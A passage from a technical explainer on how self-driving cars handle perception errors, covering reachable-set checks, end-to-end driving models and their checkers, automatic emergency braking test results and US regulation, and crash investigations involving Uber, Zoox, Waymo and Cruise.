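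The reachable set starts from the object's measured position and speed, with a margin for measurement error. The software then expands it a fraction of a second at a time, adding every position the object could reach by accelerating, braking or turning. If the object's speed is unknown, the set is larger. In Tempe, Uber's software treated Herzberg as stationary after discarding her earlier positions. A reachable-set calculation would have included every speed and direction at which she might have been moving.

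The limits still usually depend on the label. One remedy for misclassification is to calculate a set for every plausible label and have the car avoid every position in any of the sets. The table gives invented limits for the person in the crossing example, who starts with a sideways speed of 1.4 metres per second and no speed along the lane.

| Label | Assumed limits | Furthest towards the car's path in 2 s | Furthest along the lane in 2 s |
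|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Accelerates at up to 1 m/s² in any direction | 4.8 m | 2 m |
| Cyclist | Straightens up as before, accelerates along the lane at up to 2 m/s² | 1.7 m | 4 m |
| Vehicle | Straightens up twice as hard after half a second, accelerates along the lane at up to 3 m/s² | 1.2 m | 6 m |
| All three | Union of the sets | 4.8 m | 6 m |

With the union, the car would start braking 29.1 metres from the crossing point whichever label was most probable, because the pedestrian set already reaches the car's path.

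Using the union makes the car more cautious, which can delay traffic. If, for example, a cyclist is riding uphill in the next lane at 3 metres per second, 1.5 metres from the car's path, a union that includes the pedestrian set has to allow for the person turning and entering that path in about 1.7 seconds. A car 29 metres behind needs 2.8 seconds to draw level, so it has to slow down. A rule that used only the cyclist set, with half a metre for wobbling, would let the car pass. If the car has to follow the cyclist for 200 metres, it and everyone behind it lose about 50 seconds.

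A designer can reduce this drawback by leaving out improbable labels. In the earlier near-tie, the network gave probabilities of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.46 for cyclist and 0.06 for vehicle. A threshold of 0.1 would remove the vehicle set and keep the other two. But if an overconfident network labels a pedestrian "cyclist" with a probability of 0.99, the same threshold removes the pedestrian set, and the car again relies on one wrong label.

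Excluding labels on physical grounds would be safer. Someone pushing a bicycle can't move at 10 metres per second, so the checker can drop the pedestrian set for an object moving that fast. It would keep the set for anything slow enough to be a person on foot, whatever probability the classifier gave the pedestrian label.

Slowing down also helps, because reachable sets, like existence regions, shrink as the car's stopping time falls. With the response time and braking used above, a pedestrian could stray 7.4 metres from their expected position when the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, but only 2.4 metres at half that speed.

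*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, lists a version called PURSS that takes uncertain perception into account. A union of sets still can't help with a missed obstacle, because the checker has no position from which to start the calculation.

### Does an end-to-end network avoid the problem?

An end-to-end network turns sensor readings into a path or driving commands without passing a label from one program to another. This removes two of the problems in Tempe. The network doesn't have to choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and no label change can trigger the deletion of an object's earlier positions. The numbers inside the network could reflect both the wheels and the walking legs, and both could affect the planned path.

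The network still has to learn that someone walking beside a bicycle may cross the road. If it learns the shortcut described earlier, that wheels near a person mean a rider, it may drive as though the person will follow the lane. The car would then make the same mistake without producing a wrong label. Even without labels, a network that receives only the last half second of sensor data has little movement to learn from.

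The chip company NVIDIA argues that reasoning will help with rare situations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced an end-to-end driving model called Alpamayo in January 2026. According to the technology publication TechInformed, he said the model would break unusual situations down into ordinary ones that the car can handle. For a person pushing a bicycle, the ordinary situation would be someone walking across the road. This is a reasonable hope, but the model first has to detect that the person is walking.

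Waymo is more sceptical of purely end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that they had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates on. Waymo has tried the approach and has far more driverless experience than most of its rivals, so its opinion carries some weight. But Thirumalai gave no error rates, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

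A stronger argument against end-to-end systems is that the cause of an error is harder to find. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read a log of every label and predicted path. With a purely end-to-end network, they might have had only the sensor data and the car's commands. They could still have looked for evidence of the cause by experiment, such as removing the bicycle from the recorded images to see whether the planned path changed. But that takes more work than reading a log, and editing an image may affect the network in other ways.

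Some developers keep outputs that engineers can inspect. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical representations and can be trained together, as in an end-to-end network. The model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a description of the road, which software can use to check the result while the car is driving. These outputs reintroduce labels, which may be wrong, but the planner no longer has to rely on them alone.

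NVIDIA uses text for a similar purpose. Its Alpamayo 2 Super model produces a planned path and a reasoning trace, a short account of why the car should take that path. NVIDIA says the trace helps developers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. For example, a trace that mentions a cyclist when the camera shows someone walking would be a useful clue. However, the same model produces both the trace and the path, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model chose the path for that reason.

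### What checks the new systems

To correct an error in perception, a checker needs its own information about the road. The companies differ in how they provide that information and in how much they disclose.

| Company | Check on the main driving system | Does the checker have its own perception? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | A parallel, conventionally programmed driving system | Apparently yes, but it may share sensors |
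| Waymo | A separate validation layer based on AI | Not stated; it seems to use some output from the main model |
| Mobileye, in its 2017 design | RSS rules | None described for the rules; two subsystems detect each object |
| Tesla | No separate checker described by Axios | Unknown |

#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's software pairs an end-to-end network with what the company calls a classical safety stack. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that this provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The term "classical perception" also appears on an NVIDIA product page. NVIDIA describes its Halos operating system for robotaxis as having a layer of rule-based functions that includes perception and automatic emergency braking.

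Together, these descriptions suggest that the second system detects objects for itself. They don't establish that it has separate sensors or different training data. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks" without explaining how independent they are.

How the second system takes control also matters. Huang described an evaluator that switches to the simpler system when the car isn't very confident about a situation. If the evaluator relied on the main model's confidence, a confident mistake about a pedestrian would leave the main model in charge. Emergency braking that could act at any time would not have this weakness.

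Abbaspour and colleagues recommend cautious switching rules and cross-checks between different kinds of sensors to prevent hands-free driving from switching on where it shouldn't. The same precautions would make sense for NVIDIA's evaluator.

According to an interview published by S&P Global, NVIDIA also puts tens of thousands of monitors into its driving software, and those inside the AI models are similar to the error checks in computer memory. Such monitors may catch a corrupted number, but a network can produce a wrong label even when none of its numbers are corrupted.

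The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses NVIDIA's software, received the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessor. The score covers crash protection as well as driver assistance, so it doesn't measure how often the classical system corrects the end-to-end network.

#### Waymo

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer intervenes. The post does not explain where the layer gets its information about other road users.

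According to Waymo's 2025 description, the part of the main model that generates paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation", and the model's explicit objects make safety checks possible while the car is driving. The validation layer therefore seems to depend at least partly on the main model's perception. It could still catch a path that runs straight through a correctly located person. But if it applied cyclist limits to that person because of a wrong label, it could make the same mistake as the checker in the crossing example.

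Waymo also says the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. This may help it handle complicated situations, but unlike with the RSS formula, engineers can't prove what the learned software will output in every case.

A checker of this kind can also enforce only the limits it has. Waymo had described the layer four months before its car detected possibly deep water and kept driving. The recall report doesn't explain what the layer did, so the event is only weak evidence about the layer's quality.

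#### Mobileye

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to deal with sensing errors before the RSS rules are applied, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object, rather than by giving the rules a separate perception system. They estimate that this design could meet the target of one fatality per billion hours after tests on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

The saving apparently comes from multiplying the two error rates, which requires independent errors. If two subsystems each made a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, independently of each other, they would fail together about once in a billion hours. But if 5% of their errors had a shared cause, they would fail together about once in 630,000 hours.

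The design could still protect a mislabelled person if either subsystem alone could make the car brake. If the software merged the two sets of detections and gave each object one label, RSS would apply that label's limits even if the label was wrong. The paper dates from 2017, and Mobileye's current cars may work differently.

#### Tesla and a contrasting design

Axios doesn't mention a separate checker for Tesla's camera-only, end-to-end system, though Tesla may have one. If that checker also depends on the cameras, darkness or glare could affect both it and the main driving system, even if different programs process the images.

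Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, is more explicit about its backup. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes automatic emergency braking that runs alongside the main driving system but independently of it, with its own sensing and control hardware. A failed sensor or a wrong label in the main system therefore need not affect the emergency braking. But the braking system might rely on labels of its own, and the assessment does not report how often that system prevents a collision that the main system would have caused.

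## What backup braking achieves, and where it fails

Robotaxi companies have published too little about their backup braking for outsiders to measure how many collisions it prevents. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a much longer record in ordinary cars, where it backs up a human driver.

The most widely quoted figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), AEB that responds to pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. Jessica Cicchino made that estimate by comparing police-reported crashes of 2017 to 2020 models with and without the system. RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids*, an article for motorcyclists, quotes her estimate of a 30% reduction in crashes that injured someone.

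For every 100 pedestrian crashes among cars without the system, a similar group of cars with it would have about 73. But the cars weren't randomly assigned to drivers, and people who choose a car with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully. If they do, the system accounts for less of the difference.

Cicchino found no difference between the two groups at night on roads without artificial lighting. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the 27% average probably overstates how many deaths the systems prevent. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles tested for pedestrian AEB in the dark earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. Some systems have improved since. According to the AASHTO Journal, the motoring organisation AAA tested four vehicles on a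 closed course and called the recent progress promising, but it got mixed results when the pedestrian dummy wore high-visibility clothing.

The 27% figure can't be applied to an automated car. Human drivers often miss pedestrians because they are tired or looking at a phone. Neither problem affects a radar, so AEB has many easy cases to catch. An automated car's errors are more likely to come from darkness or an unusual object, which may also cause the backup to fail.

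### Braking only for what the software recognises

The 2025 IIHS tests give some idea of how a backup can fail when a person is plainly in the road. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the track in the dark. They changed the dummy's clothing and varied the lighting from none to 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends for crosswalks. The table shows the average percentage by which each car reduced its speed with its low beams on.

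| Car | Added light | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
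| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. The reflective strips were on the dummy's limbs and joints, much like those on a road worker's outfit. David Kidd, who ran the study, explains that such strips help human drivers because they move in the pattern of a walking person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore them.

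More light sometimes made the braking worse. With the dummy in white, the Honda lost 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. The results look more like a failure to recognise a person than a failure to detect an object, since a brighter road should make detection easier. However, IIHS doesn't know the cause, and a strong reflection can also overload a camera.

Many production systems brake only after they have recognised a vehicle or a pedestrian. Their radar picks up manhole covers, road signs and bridges as well as people, and it often can't tell how high off the ground an object is. Designers therefore tend to make the system ignore a stationary radar echo until camera software has confirmed what the object is. This prevents a lot of needless braking, but it makes the backup depend on a classifier.

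Such a backup can repeat the main driving system's mistake. If an AEB system brakes only when one label reaches a probability of 0.8, it won't brake in the earlier example, where pedestrian (0.48) and cyclist (0.46) nearly tie. Adding the two probabilities would fix this example, but it wouldn't help with a dummy in reflective strips if the network gave every category of person a low score.

The Subaru's success shows that a car can handle these conditions at 25 mph with existing equipment. Its system uses a pair of cameras, which can measure the distance to an object by comparing their two views, without first identifying the object. That may be why it did better, but the tests weren't designed to isolate the cause, and they covered only three models.

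### One false alarm in a million decisions

A label-free check avoids the recognition problem but has to be extraordinarily reliable about empty road. Suppose it decides ten times a second whether to brake, and wrongly decides to brake once in a million decisions. That sounds very rare, but the check makes 36,000 decisions an hour:

time between false alarms = 1,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 28 hours

If the car needs the backup once every 10,000 hours, the check produces about 360 false alarms for each real emergency. When the brakes come on, the chance that the danger is real is therefore under 0.3%.

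| False alarms per decision | Time between false alarms | False alarms for each real need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 3,600 |
| 1 in a million | 28 hours | 360 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2,800 hours | 3.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 28,000 hours | 0.36 |

At one false alarm per million decisions, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly about 1,080 times a day. The ratio of false alarms to real needs for backup braking gets worse as the main driving system improves. If better software halves the number of real needs, the number of false alarms stays the same, so there are 720 false alarms for each real need.

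Whether 360 to 1 is acceptable depends on how harmful a false alarm is. The earlier planning example treated a collision as 10,000 times as harmful as a needless slowdown, so 360 needless slowdowns would be worth accepting to prevent one collision. But a backup that acts late has to brake hard. If a needless hard stop in traffic is 100 times as harmful as a needless slowdown, 360 of them are as harmful as 36,000 slowdowns, and the backup does more harm than good.

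Much of the harm from mistaken braking depends on how closely another car is following. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes by mistake for one second at 7 metres per second squared, then continues at 13 metres per second. A driver following 10 metres behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, hits the car at a closing speed of nearly 3 metres per second. The same driver would avoid the collision if following 15 metres behind.

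Designers can remove many false alarms by making the system wait for confirmation before it brakes. A wait of 0.3 seconds gives the check three more decisions. If a spurious echo has an even chance of disappearing at each one, one false alarm in eight remains, which cuts the 360 to 45. But errors often persist, as the wrong labels in Tempe did. If the echo has a 95% chance of persisting at each decision, about 309 of the 360 false alarms remain.

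Waiting also uses up road. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 6 metres in 0.3 seconds. If it had just enough room to stop, it now hits the person at:

√(2 × 7 × 6) ≈ 9.2 metres per second

That is about 33 kilometres per hour, for a delay too short for most people to notice. Uber's one-second action suppression was a much longer delay of the same kind.

A compromise is to brake lightly while waiting. If the car slows at 3 metres per second squared during the 0.3 seconds and then brakes fully, it reaches the person at about 6.9 metres per second instead of 9.2. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by less than 1 metre per second, which a following driver can easily adjust to.

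### The American standard

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

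The standard specifies the results a system must achieve and leaves the method to manufacturers, so it permits systems that depend on classifying objects. The final rule, as published on GovInfo, lists two kinds of test device, a vehicle and a pedestrian, and has no test with a bicycle. A system that had never learned to recognise a person pushing a bicycle could therefore pass.

The final rule also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Both tests are run at about 50 mph, and the system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more (roughly 2.5 metres per second squared).

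These tests can catch a system that reliably mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle, but they can't establish that false alarms are rare. A check makes 100 decisions in a ten-second run, so a check that brakes needlessly once every 28 hours would fail about one run in 10,000.

Complaints from truck drivers suggest there are many other triggers. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, mentions braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. FMVSS 127 doesn't apply to vehicles that heavy.

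Car manufacturers have resisted the standard since it appeared. After they petitioned for changes, NHTSA revised the rules for warning signals and corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, but it denied their other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Their trade association challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard.

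On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency is still collecting comments, and the 2029 date stands until it issues a final rule, although the announcement's title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is settled. NHTSA says 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

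Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found it especially odd that the government was also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking. The Subaru results partly support the group, because at least one manufacturer had largely solved the problem of darkness at 25 mph by 2023. They don't show that the whole industry can do it at 45 mph by 2029 without more false alarms.

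### Two motorcycles behind a Zoox car

Hard braking for a false alarm has caused collisions in automated cars. Zoox's March 2025 recall (25E019) covers two of them, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver.

The first crash happened in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024. A Zoox vehicle braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind.

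In San Francisco the predicted collision was apparently with the motorcycle. If so, braking was the wrong response even if the prediction had been right, because slowing down brings a car closer to whatever is approaching from behind. A backup that can only brake should ignore such hazards. The filing's chronology refers only to the driving software, so it doesn't show whether the main driving system or the collision checker braked the car.

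NHTSA opened an investigation that May. Zoox updated its test vehicles in July and its driverless robotaxis in November. It told the agency that neither problem had recurred since the second crash or ever occurred on the robotaxis. It also argued that neither was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were rare and the harm was minor. Zoox still filed the recall, "in light of NHTSA's position" and, it said, in the interest of transparency.

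Zoox's objection is reasonable for two minor collisions, but both involved motorcyclists, and a rider who hits a braking car has much less protection than someone in another car. Either crash could have been serious if the rider had been going slightly faster.

### The child in Santa Monica

Hard braking for a real danger can greatly reduce the harm even if it can't prevent the collision. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car queued on the other side of the street and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to hospital.

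Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so braking removed at least 87% of it. Neither account says whether the main driving system or a separate backup applied the brakes, so the crash is evidence of what fast automatic braking can do, but only indirect evidence about backups.

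Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It attributes the figure to a peer-reviewed model that it doesn't name. The model may be the one Waymo uses in its collision tests. That model represents a sober, rested driver who always looks at the road ahead, and the company says nobody drives that well all the time.

The claim is plausible because it requires only a small difference in response time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The imagined human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph, which is less time than most people take to move a foot to the brake pedal.

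However, the comparison takes the situation as given, apparently including the speed. A careful driver might have passed a queue of cars outside a school more slowly. Braking at a given rate over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, so it is easy to estimate how much this would have mattered:

removed by the Waymo car = 17² − 6² = 253

Since 15² is only 225, the same braking from 15 mph would have stopped the car before it reached her. The fully attentive human driver in Waymo's model slows only from 17 to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14², or 93, and so could have stopped in time from a little under 10 mph.

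The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but the NTSB places the collision about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in less than two seconds.

NHTSA's investigation covers this earlier decision, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency opened it on 28 January to find out whether the car had been cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to posted speed limits. It is also examining what the car did after the impact. Waymo's reply reprints the agency's questions, which include how many times each of the company's cars has passed through a school zone.

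In March the NTSB said it was still investigating all aspects of the crash. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the crash but gives no outcome. It mainly covers a new NHTSA inquiry into whether a Waymo software update failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

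### After the car has stopped

Self-driving software also has to control what the car does after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

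Cruise explained the error in a recall filing the following month. The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. That rule is sensible when another car has scraped a door, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash, but it is dangerous when a person is beneath the car.

Here the software misclassified an event rather than an object, but the error caused harm in the same way as the wrong label in Tempe. The software chose the wrong category, then followed a rule suited to that category. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that October.

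A simpler rule would keep the car still after any contact until a person had checked around it. This would block a lane, usually for a few minutes. The Waymo car in Santa Monica behaved roughly this way. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote worker in Michigan called 911 before giving the car directions to the kerb.

Such a rule still depends on the car detecting that someone may be in danger. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right next to it. The robotaxi then began to move. It didn't touch the person again, and the collision had caused only minor injuries, but Zoox suspended all its driverless operations while it looked for the cause.

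The resulting recall, 25E037, covered 270 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the software could lose track of someone lying in certain positions right beside a stopped or barely moving vehicle. Zoox considered this highly unlikely at higher speeds and noted that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. Zoox installed a fix on every vehicle within two weeks of the crash.

A collision check that looks only for detected obstacles would have let the robotaxi depart, since nothing appeared to be in the way. Tracking history could help, because someone who was beside the car a moment ago is probably still there if the sensors haven't recorded them leaving. The car could also stay stopped until it had confirmed that the ground around it was clear, as the checker in Zoox's patent does for the road ahead. That would sometimes make a robotaxi wait for no reason, but waiting at a standstill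 is a much smaller problem than braking hard at speed.

### Problems that no braking rule can repair

A braking rule acts on what the sensors register. If a pane of glass, or thick smoke as in Zoox's 2026 recall, hides an obstacle from every sensor, even the most cautious rule cannot respond to it. A check for obstacles may also miss a hole where the road has collapsed, because there is no object to detect. Confirming that there is ground ahead would catch some of these cases, but only if the car can stop within the distance it has confirmed.

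A backup braking rule also cannot stop the car in time if someone appears too close to it. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van at 3 metres per second, starts 1.5 metres from the car's path, and would reach it just as the car does. The car has half a second to respond. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the car can stop within that time only if it is travelling at no more than 7 × 0.2, or 1.4 metres per second. This is walking pace, which no city would accept beside every parked van. Designers can lower the speed near schools and queues of parked cars, where children are likely, and rely on braking to make the remaining collisions less severe.

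Harmless objects that look solid cause the opposite problem. A drifting plastic bag, a cloud of exhaust or a low branch can return laser pulses from the middle of a lane. A label-free check must brake for these objects unless it has a way to ignore them. It can ignore clusters with very few points, but a distant pedestrian may also return very few. It can ignore things that appear only for a moment, but this requires the wait described above. A designer can also add a classifier that recognises bags and exhaust, but then the backup won't brake for anything solid that the classifier mistakes for one of them.
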